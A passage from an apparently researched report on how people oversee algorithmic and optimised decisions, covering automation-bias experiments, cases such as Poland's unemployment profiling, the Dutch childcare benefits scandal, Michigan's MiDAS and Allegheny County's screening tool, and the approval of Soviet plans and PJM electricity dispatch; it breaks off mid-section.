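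*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a large benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI was wrong, participants still answered correctly 47.5% of the time with its explanation and 27.5% with only its answer. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without.

One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so the reader can check the explanation against the text. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso 2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues that is consistent with this. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people told the two apart better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. If a plan's explanation is that Clinic 12 receives 80 treatments "because demand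 there is rising," the approver has nothing to check. It would be better to explain that the clinic used 78 last quarter, since the approver can ask the clinic to confirm that.

### Why people give way

Accepting the machine's answer saves reviewers the effort of checking it. Beck and colleagues randomly required half of their workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An agency that demands a written justification for every refusal should expect fewer refusals, and some of those lost may have been justified. Offering a bonus made no difference in the experiment, but it was only 75 pence for the top tenth of workers.

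A system's good record gives people a reason to stop checking it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola found that systems that supply direct answers are associated with growing reliance, and that people who had come to rely on such a system were worse at spotting even obvious errors when it later went wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a more accurate AI judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a less accurate one. Beck and colleagues, however, found no lasting effect from making the AI's first three figures all right or all wrong. Three figures in a few minutes may be too short a record to build or destroy trust.

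Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that reliability also makes it expensive to keep reviewers motivated. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their research. For example, suppose that checking a plan takes a reviewer £100 worth of effort and finds half of all faults, and that the agency pays only for faults found. To make checking worthwhile, the agency has to pay £2,000 per fault found if one plan in ten is faulty, and £200,000 if one in a thousand is.

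Another reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A manager who would have estimated 50 treatments for a clinic may settle on 70 after reading 80 in the plan, and think the difference too small to raise. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The manager may also count the same evidence twice. Alex Moehring, who studies how people combine their own information with an AI's, told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that people fail to allow for the overlap between the two. If the manager and the optimiser both used last year's census, their agreement is little evidence that the census was right.

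Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make all of this worse by turning scrutiny into routine acceptance. The experiments support this less directly. Every screener in the competition had two and a half minutes, so that study can't show what effect more time would have had. Beck and colleagues set no time limit, and total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After they adjusted for differences between workers, slower workers caught more errors but also objected to more correct figures.

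The loss of skill among people who supervise machines is an old concern. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI when a task lies slightly outside their expertise, so experience in a neighbouring field may not make up for the lost skill.

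Refusing and approving a plan also carry unequal blame, partly because of timing. An approver who holds up a plan has to explain the delay that week to people waiting for supplies, while the harm from a faulty plan may take months to appear. Some approvers may prefer not to know about a fault. In a study of loan decisions that the HBS AI Institute describes, Alex Chan found that people wanted an AI's predictions but avoided explanations that would make them face a conflict between profit and fairness. The experiments on checking provide little evidence about blame, because nobody in them had to answer for the harm an error might cause.

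### When accepting a doubtful plan is rational

A careful, unbiased reviewer can still have good reason to approve a plan they doubt. Suppose that 2% of plans are faulty, and that the reviewer doubts 30% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the reviewer doubts 6 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so 98 of the 104 doubted plans, or about 94%, are sound.

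Refusing all 104 plans would stop 6 faulty ones but also reject 98 sound ones. This is the better choice only if approving a faulty plan does more than $98/6 \approx 16.3$ times as much harm as refusing a sound one. If a needless refusal delays medicine by a week and a typical fault sends some clinics too many boxes, signing may be better. If a fault could leave a district without medicine for a whole quarter, refusing could easily be justified.

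A reviewer's incentives can differ from the public's. Suppose that reviewers are blamed for only one in five of the faulty plans they sign. Refusing a plan would then be in the reviewer's interest only if the blame for a fault were over 80 times as bad as the blame for a needless refusal. A reviewer who responds sensibly to those incentives signs everything, so the approval is nominal even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased.

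This calculation covers only signing and refusing, but a reviewer can also ask questions. Suppose a faulty plan costs ten times as much as a needless refusal, which is too little to justify refusing every doubted plan. If a phone call would reveal whether a doubted plan is sound, 104 calls would prevent the approval of 6 faulty plans and save as much as avoiding 60 needless refusals. Each call is worth making if it costs less than about 58% as much as a needless refusal. An agency could therefore get more from its reviewers by making it easier to ask questions than by urging them to refuse more often.

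Training helps if it makes reviewers better at telling faulty plans from sound ones. A reviewer who, after training, doubts 60% of faulty plans but still only 10% of sound ones should refuse a doubted plan once a fault would do about 8 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious doesn't lower this threshold. If they come to doubt 60% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones, it stays at 16.3 times, because their doubts are no more informative than before.

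Training does not change how rare faults are, how long the reviewer has, or who takes the blame for a delay, which may partly explain why instructions to be vigilant have had so little effect in experiments. Choosing reviewers who are more sceptical of AI might help somewhat. In the emissions experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they let fewer wrong figures through, although they also rejected more right ones. The researchers could not randomise people's attitudes, so training reviewers to be more sceptical might not have the same effect.

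### When people do not defer

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc expected to find automation bias among people making public-sector decisions, but did not find it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) reports their three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm's advice no more closely than the same advice from a human expert, even when other information gave them reason to doubt it. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched their stereotypes about a group, which is called selective adherence. It made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

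The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm and childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. All three experiments compared an algorithm with an expert, so they show that people didn't defer more to the algorithm, but not that people examined the advice. An approver who followed advice selectively would catch some faults and miss others. They might approve a plan that wrongly cuts supplies to a district with a reputation for waste, but would question the same cut to a well-regarded district.

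Whether an experiment finds automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it asked experts to do tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Officials who review plans for their own district are more like the experts, which is a reason to expect less automation bias from them than the overall count suggests.

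Many people also reject good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting as tasks in which people with AI help often do worse than the AI would alone. Anyone who accepted every answer would do as well as the AI, so people who do worse must overrule it wrongly more often than rightly. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes a pricing study in which participants were reluctant to accept recommendations that surprised them. Only half asked for an explanation, and even those who did often kept their original price.

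The same person can both accept bad advice and reject good advice. An agency that responds to automation bias by rewarding overrides may therefore get mostly unnecessary overrides.

### From one screen to a whole plan

In all of these experiments, the researchers could score people against an answer, even if it was only an expert panel's verdict, and the task fitted on a screen or in a short file. But nobody can look up the best allocation of medicine for a country, and in an economic plan, two depots that both close in March may be listed thousands of lines apart.

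In the experiments, people caught only 31% of errors when the rule was at the bottom of the screen, and they may catch fewer in an economic plan when nobody has written the rule down. But officials can have weeks to review a plan, colleagues to consult and a reason to care about the result. The online workers had a minute per table and none of these advantages. The catch rates therefore don't transfer to economic plans. The more useful finding is that people do better when they have something specific to check and know enough to check it.

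### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people had to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these methods led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than when they were immediately shown the suggestion and an explanation.

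People gave the worst ratings to the methods that most reduced overreliance on the machine, so an agency that introduces one should expect reviewers to look for ways round it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer takes time on every case, including the great majority in which the machine is right, and some reviewers will then keep their own answer even when the machine's is better.

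Before opening the optimiser's plan, a manager can write down what twenty clinics should receive, though nobody could draw up the whole national plan by hand. At ten minutes a clinic, this takes over three hours and covers about 2% of the facilities in Sierra Leone's plan. Comparing the two sets of figures could reveal a forecast that is too high everywhere, but would probably miss a fault at a single clinic.

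The agency could instead ask every facility to record its own estimate for one product before seeing the plan, then look into the largest differences between the estimates and the plan. At ten minutes each, 1,058 facilities would spend about 176 hours in total, but they could all do it on the same morning. Staff know their patients, and their estimates would not be influenced by the machine's figure. They also want medicine for their own clinic, though, and would have a reason to exaggerate if they learned that a high estimate brings a larger delivery.

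## What happened when officials signed off algorithmic decisions

Wrong answers in these experiments harmed nobody, but officials in several countries have had to confirm or reject algorithmic decisions about people's benefits and families. Researchers and auditors have examined the results. The most useful facts about each case are what the system decided, what the official saw, how long the official had to decide, how often the official disagreed, and what followed.

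### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About one in three people were put in the third profile and could get almost no help. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, such as age and education. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other 16 from fixed lists. The program then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

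Counsellors saw the answers and the result but not the formula, which the labour ministry kept secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. Interviews in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people.

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, or between one and two cases in each caseload of 234. Almost half of the counsellors had used the option at least once. Anyone who changed a profile had to type in a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think this was one reason for the low figure. Their explanation fits the emissions experiment, in which workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction.

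The 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also steer the result through the answers they chose. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some also made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the program's score. An auditor who counted only the recorded changes would have missed these judgements, good and bad.

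A counsellor could judge whether someone needed training, but even an hour-long interview would not have shown whether the formula's cut-offs were in the right place. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and it later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. A person's profile therefore depended partly on cut-offs that officials had chosen to divide up a budget. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

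The people in the third profile could not appeal. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 on data protection grounds, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* credits campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog with forcing the decision. The counsellors' power to change individual profiles seems to have played little part.

*How context matters* (2025), a newer study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which officials work. It groups those conditions into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A caseload of 234 and an on-screen warning would discourage even a counsellor with no automation bias from disagreeing with the algorithm.

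### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a model that scored applications for childcare and rent benefits by their risk of containing errors. The highest-scoring applications became candidates for manual review. The authorities withheld payment until an employee had reviewed the application and decided whether to pay the original amount or a corrected one.

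The employees reportedly knew that the model had selected a family but not why. An employee who knows only that the risk is high has to look for anything suspicious, instead of checking for a specific problem, such as a missing invoice, and closing the case. They may also treat the score itself as a reason for suspicion, and they can't object to a bad reason they haven't seen. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

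Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The scandal brought down the government.

In April 2022 the Dutch junior finance minister sent parliament an analysis of which citizens staff had reviewed after the model selected them (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Staff skipped some applications with high scores, such as those they had checked recently. To judge the reviews, we would also need to know how often staff cleared a family and how often they were right to do so.

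Even perfect reviewers could not have made the outcome fair if the selection was biased. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 families, and 5% of the families in each group made a mistake on their forms. The model sends 400 families from the first group to review and 100 from the second. A perfect reviewer will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. Every decision is correct, but families in the first group are four times as likely to face a penalty, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot detect the difference.

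The Dutch tax authorities have had similar trouble with other tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) is a letter from the data protection regulator about a separate Risk Analysis Model (RAM). After a report by the accountancy firm KPMG, the government concluded that its use of RAM had not met the privacy, security and archiving rules of the time. The regulator's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) assesses the tax authorities' plan for testing their selection tools. The assessment dates from February 2026, more than six years after the authorities last used the childcare model.

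### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for fraudulent benefit claims. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes the process. MiDAS compared the records of employers and claimants, flagged suspects and sent them a questionnaire through an electronic mailbox that many had no reason to check. They had 10 days to reply. They then received a letter saying they had been charged with fraud, and after a 30-day appeal period the system began to take money from their wages and tax refunds.

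No human reviewed most cases, but in others an investigator took over from the program. The state later re-examined both kinds. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share the agency reversed |
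|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate that people often quote for MiDAS comes from an early review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final total was 43,928 reversals, about 70% of the fraud findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

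The table covers only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. The 44% is therefore the share of signed findings that were wrong. We can't conclude from it that investigators halved the error rate, and very different amounts of checking could have produced the same figure.

If the cases sent to investigators were as bad as the others, 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong. Investigators who confirmed all 15 sound ones must then have stopped about 73 of the 85 wrong ones to bring the error rate down to 44%. If the program instead sent them its stronger cases, of which only 44 in 100 were wrong, they could have confirmed every case without checking any. Determining which happened would require knowing how many people the investigators cleared.

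On either assumption, findings that an investigator had handled were wrong almost as often as they were right. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), partly explains why. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part, and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would seem to have earned $500 every week, even while on benefits.

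An investigator who relied on the same average had no independent evidence and would have seen the same apparent fraud. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that a phone call could have prevented some of the accusations. Not every reversal proves innocence, though, because the agency dropped findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't cooperate.

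The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people and that those who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### When governments remove the check

MiDAS decided 40,195 cases with no official involved, so they are not examples of officials deferring to a machine. Neither is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government removed human checking from a process for reclaiming welfare payments. Amnesty International Australia describes the result as the "indiscriminate issuance of erroneous debts" to people who were already vulnerable.

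Robodebt, which critics of human approval sometimes cite alongside the Polish and Dutch cases, shows how much harm a system can do without human checks. If anything, that is a reason to have them. It isn't evidence that checks become less effective over time, or that the officials who used to do the checking had become careless. Michigan seems to have concluded that a human check was needed. It stopped automatic findings of fraud in August 2015 and has since left them to trained staff.

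Software can also leave the decision to an official but remove some of the options. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026), a data scientist who supports the US military, describes a risk assessment tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency removed the tool's option to recommend release, and one study estimated that this halved the number of people released. Even an officer who studied every file would no longer see a recommendation to release someone.

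Talbert's other example is a program that disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use. It leads them through a series of screens and produces the written explanation that judges later read. If the program makes a line of reasoning hard to use, that reasoning is missing from the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to consider it. Talbert is making a legal argument and doesn't measure how often this changes a decision, but his examples suggest that a complete file doesn't prove an official weighed the alternatives.

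### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county investigates. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from their home or to be the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

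The county later discovered that the software had been misreading some of the data, often as zero, so staff had seen some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff decided on 11,802 reports. The fault gave them an unplanned test with real errors.

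Staff investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, so they overrode it about a third of the time, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 57% of the calls that were given the label by mistake.

Staff did much better when the score was too low and, unlike the volunteers in the flight simulator, often noticed what the machine had missed. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they picked the right families. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

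The staff paid some attention to the tool. The share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45% after it was introduced, but they chose different calls. They investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

Staff judgement reduced false alarms, but only slightly. If one mandatory label in ten were wrong, staff would investigate 660 of every 1,000 labelled calls, including 57 with a wrong label. The share of wrong labels would fall from 10% among all labelled calls to about 8.6% among those investigated. This may slightly understate how good their judgement was, since a call can be alarming enough to investigate even if the score is wrong.

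De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had the details of the call and time to look up the family in the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records.

None of the other groups had all of this. Michigan's investigators could be looking at the same averaged wages as the program. Polish counsellors met the unemployed person and had chosen whom to help before the program was introduced, but they had five minutes and no way to tell what a correct profile would be. The Dutch employees reportedly had no explanation of the score, but neither did the staff in Allegheny. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault to the Allegheny staff, or might have persuaded them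 that they didn't need to open the records. An explanation therefore seems to matter less than independent evidence and the time to use it.

The requirements for overriding the tool don't explain the difference either. Poland required a written justification and Allegheny required a supervisor's approval, which sounds at least as burdensome. The override rates aren't directly comparable, because Poland's covers every case and Allegheny's covers only the calls with the highest scores, but the gap between 0.58% in Poland and 34% in Allegheny is too large for paperwork to explain. One difference may be that Allegheny had the resources to investigate only a limited number of families. Setting aside a doubtful alarm freed an investigator for another family, so staff had a practical reason to disagree with the tool as well as a reason to agree.

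The study examines past decisions, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most. It shows that officials can check a machine, but not how long they will remain able to, because its data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool arrived. Staff who join later will never have done the job without a score, and the study leaves open whether they would do as well.

### Ben Green's two objections

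Many governments have made human oversight a legal requirement or an official policy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise the official's freedom to disagree. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines the word.

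Green first objects that people can't do the job these policies give them. A government can easily satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions by having an official confirm everything. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

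Green's second objection is that requiring officials to sign off makes flawed systems acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how to use them. That freedom removed an obstacle to using the scores, but it protects nobody if judges can't tell a good score from a bad one. Green adds that agencies and suppliers can blame the official at the bottom of the hierarchy when something goes wrong.

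Green's evidence supports the claim that a government shouldn't assume oversight works until somebody has shown that it does. The first objection is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm. Green mentions the Allegheny study but sets it against evidence that wrong advice from an algorithm makes experts' judgements worse. Both findings can be true, because people with the right records and enough time may succeed where others fail.

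The second objection depends on the first. Allegheny County defends its tool partly by saying that its staff are willing to use their own judgement, and the study suggests that this is partly true. The objection also depends on what governments would do without the oversight requirement. Some might give up the algorithm, but others might run it without any official, as Michigan did. Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight. He wants agencies to publicly justify the algorithm and present evidence for the oversight before they use the algorithm.

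The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has since raised similar doubts. Its September 2025 report on human oversight of automated decisions lists common but flawed assumptions about how such oversight works, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Amnesty International's (2026) study of risk profiling in countries including Denmark, France and the Netherlands goes further, giving officials, lawyers and judges arguments for contesting the systems themselves. That would be the right response if the problem were what the systems do rather than how carefully people review them.

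### What carries over to economic plans

Each of these decisions concerned a particular person or family. People whom MiDAS had accused of fraud knew whether the accusation was true and could say so, and the state could reopen their files and telephone them years later. The harm from an economic plan is often spread too thinly to trace in this way. A patient who finds that a clinic has run out of medicine can't tell whether the plan was wrong or the lorry was late. If a slightly worse plan causes each of 1,058 clinics to turn away one more patient, the state has no files showing which patients the plan harmed.

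Most of the decisions could also be corrected one at a time. If a counsellor in Poland changed one person's profile, this had little effect on anyone else's. In a plan, correcting one allocation means changing another. When the two clinics share 100 treatments, a manager who raises the second clinic's delivery from 20 to 50 has to take 30 from the first. The manager therefore needs to be right about both clinics, because an override that helps one can make the whole plan worse.

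The amount of evidence is also a problem. Hotline staff in Allegheny could look up hundreds of details about one family, but nobody has time to study every facility in Sierra Leone's plan that closely. A district manager with a few clinics, local stock records and experience of planning by hand is in a similar position to the hotline staff, unlike a minister who signs the national plan.

The approver of an economic plan has one advantage over these officials, which is receiving the whole plan at once. The Dutch employees saw one file at a time, so they could not see that the model was sending some groups to review more often than others. A program can add up what a plan gives to each district, income group or type of clinic, and an approver who cannot judge the individual lines may still recognise that the totals are unfair.

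## How people have approved economic plans, from Soviet five-year plans to electricity dispatch

For about sixty years, Soviet leaders approved plans for a whole economy, mostly by looking at totals. Electricity dispatchers in the United States approve a much narrower plan, which an optimiser recalculates every five minutes. Like the Soviet leaders, the dispatchers can't check their plans line by line, but they have several kinds of help that the leaders lacked.

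### Who approved the Soviet plans

Gosplan, the state planning committee, drafted the plans. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, gave it a short list of targets, and Gosplan worked out what they implied for major products such as coal and steel. Ministries divided the targets among their factories, the factories asked for the materials they needed, and Gosplan tried to reconcile these requests with the targets. The Politburo settled the larger disputes and approved the result. From 1938 the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, voted plans into law.

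Paul Gregory, an economist who worked in the Soviet archives, argues in *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (2004) that the Politburo of the 1930s concentrated on a few figures in the economic plan, above all total investment and the amount of grain the state would collect from the peasants. It left most of the detail to the ministries, whose officials kept changing the plan during the year. In Gregory's account, the plan the Politburo approved was more like an opening position in a negotiation than a set of instructions.

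The people who approved Soviet plans could hardly have examined them in much detail. Alec Nove, in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), puts the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy at about 12 million. Gosplan itself balanced supply and demand for roughly 2,000 groups of products. For each group it drew up a material balance, an account of where the product would come from and who would use it.

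A change to one balance upset others. Suppose the leaders want factories to have 100 more units of steel. Each unit of steel takes 0.5 units of coal, and each unit of coal takes 0.4 units of steel for mining equipment. A planner in a hurry adds 100 units of steel and 50 of coal to the plan. But the mines need 20 units of steel to produce that coal, so only 80 reach the factories. Delivering all 100 requires producing 125 more units of steel and 62.5 more of coal. Michael Ellman explains in *Socialist Planning* (1979) that planners often had no time to follow such changes beyond the most direct links. The leaders would have seen in the plan the 100 more units of steel they had asked for, with no sign of the shortage.

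The leaders did refuse requests on the totals they watched. Ministries regularly asked for more investment than the Politburo would grant, and it cut them back, so its approval probably limited overspending. Whether the leaders' attention helped anyone depended on what they wanted. They also watched grain collections closely, and kept enforcing them in 1932 and 1933 as a famine developed that killed millions of people.

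Having a choice of plans did not help much either. Gosplan prepared two versions of the first five-year plan, and the leaders adopted the more ambitious one. It was called the "optimal" version, although Gosplan had not used an optimiser to produce it. One of its assumptions was that there would be no serious harvest failure for five years. Its target was to raise annual pig iron output from about 3.3 million tonnes to 10 million. The leaders later raised this target to 17 million, but output in 1932 was about 6.2 million.

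Arguing for caution was a serious risk, so a reviewer would have had good reason to approve an impossible plan. In 1931 a Moscow court convicted Vladimir Groman, a Gosplan economist who had favoured lower targets, at a show trial of alleged saboteurs. In 1949 Stalin dismissed the head of Gosplan, Nikolai Voznesensky, who was accused of setting industrial targets too low, among other things. The authorities shot him the following year.

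The formal votes came late and added no scrutiny. The first five-year plan officially began in October 1928, but the Congress of Soviets, the Supreme Soviet's predecessor, ratified it only in May 1929. The second began in January 1933 and the third in January 1938, and a party congress approved each more than a year later. The Supreme Soviet met for a few days at a time and voted unanimously for about half a century. Its vote made a plan legally binding and let the government say that the people's representatives had authorised it. Because the Supreme Soviet approved every plan, its approval was nominal and gave no information about whether a plan was sound.

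### The computed plans in Hungary

In the 1960s the Hungarian economist János Kornai led a group that tried to calculate a better plan. They built a linear programming model of the economy for the five-year plan of 1966 to 1970 and divided it into a centre and a set of industries, using a method Kornai had devised with the mathematician Tamás Lipták. A model of this size was hard to solve on the computers of the time, so the group relied partly on approximations and on the judgement of planners in each industry.

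The official planners still prepared their own plan in the usual way, and the model took much of its data and many of its limits from them. It could therefore show whether a better plan existed within those limits, but it could not independently check them.

Officials took an interest in the work, but there is little evidence that it changed the plan they adopted. Most accounts come from the modellers, so it is hard to tell how often officials ignored the results and how often they cited them to support what they already wanted. Citing only the convenient results would have been worse than ignoring them all. If a ministry quotes the model only when the results support building a new steelworks, every quotation will be accurate, but people who hear only the quotations will think the results always support what the ministry wants.

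On 1 January 1968, two years into the five-year plan, the government stopped giving most companies compulsory production targets and let them respond to prices and profits instead. The Hungarian exercise therefore never tested whether officials could approve a computed plan and make an economy follow it.

### How PJM approves a dispatch

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In 2025, its customers used 92,568 megawatts on average and its total billing was $80.5 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Its dispatchers have to keep electricity supply equal to demand from moment to moment without overloading any transmission line.

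An optimiser proposes how much each running power station should produce. In a simplified form, it solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i c_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = D + b, \quad f_\ell \le k_\ell F_\ell, \quad \sum_i r_i \ge R, \quad g_i + r_i \le G_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the output of power station $i$, $c_i$ is the price its owner asks and $G_i$ is the most it can produce. $D$ is the forecast demand, $f_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that line's limit. Each station also holds back some capacity, $r_i$, in case another station fails, and these reserves must total at least $R$.

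People set the values of the other two symbols. The "load bias" $b$ is a dispatcher's correction to the demand forecast, and $k_\ell$ is the share of a line's limit that PJM allows the optimiser to use.

Shah (2024), in *Education*, describes a cycle in which the optimiser produces five versions of the dispatch every five minutes, all for a moment about ten minutes ahead. Solving them takes about a minute and a half, and dispatchers then have about two minutes to review the results. They can also start an extra run at any time. The versions differ in the load bias, according to PJM's October market manual (PJM, 2025), so the dispatcher is largely choosing between forecasts of demand.

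Nobody could check the output of every power station in two minutes. Rebecca Carroll, then PJM's director of dispatch, said in an affidavit filed with *Enhancements to PJM Dispatch and Pricing* (DeVita, 2020) that dispatchers instead consider how well power stations are following their instructions, how closely demand is tracking the forecast, and whether transmission lines are within their limits. These are all measurements of the grid itself, so they give the dispatcher evidence that doesn't come from the optimiser.

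Some faults that get past approval also show up soon afterwards. In one of Shah's examples, the owner of a solar farm has told PJM that the farm can produce 100 megawatts, but it is producing only 50. The optimiser includes the other 50 in its plan to relieve an overloaded line, and treats the overload as solved. The extra power never arrives. Within minutes, the dispatcher can see on PJM's monitoring system that the line is still overloaded, and has to call on another power station by hand.

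### How often dispatchers approved a solution in 2019

In 2019 the optimiser ran every three minutes and produced three versions each time. In *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing*, Josyula (2019) counted what dispatchers did with them. Josyula worked for Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The table gives his January figures and two numbers derived from them.

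| January 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Solutions the optimiser produced | 49,158 |
| Runs, at three solutions each | 16,386 |
| Five-minute periods in the month | 8,928 |
| Solutions that dispatchers approved | 12,177 |
| Approved solutions that PJM used to set prices | 7,656 |

Dispatchers approved 24.8% of the solutions, but they were less strict than this rate suggests, because the versions in a run are alternatives. A dispatcher who accepted one version from every run would approve only 33% of the solutions. The number of approvals was about 74% of the number of runs.

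Even the other 26% of runs were not necessarily rejected. Runs came every three minutes, but each was aimed at a five-minute period, so several runs often covered the same period and dispatchers didn't need to approve a solution from each. They approved about 1.4 solutions per five-minute period that month. These figures therefore can't show how often a dispatcher looked at a run and decided all three versions were wrong.

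A dispatcher could produce the same figures by studying the three versions carefully or by clicking on the middle one every time. An auditor would learn more from how often dispatchers switched versions and whether the version they chose had the most accurate demand forecast.

### Why dispatchers approved so few shortages

According to Josyula's figures, dispatchers were far less likely to approve a solution if it showed a reserve shortage, which means that PJM would have had less spare capacity than it aimed for. From January to May 2019, they approved 28 of the 2,341 solutions that showed a shortage, or 1.2%, compared with about 26% of all the other solutions.

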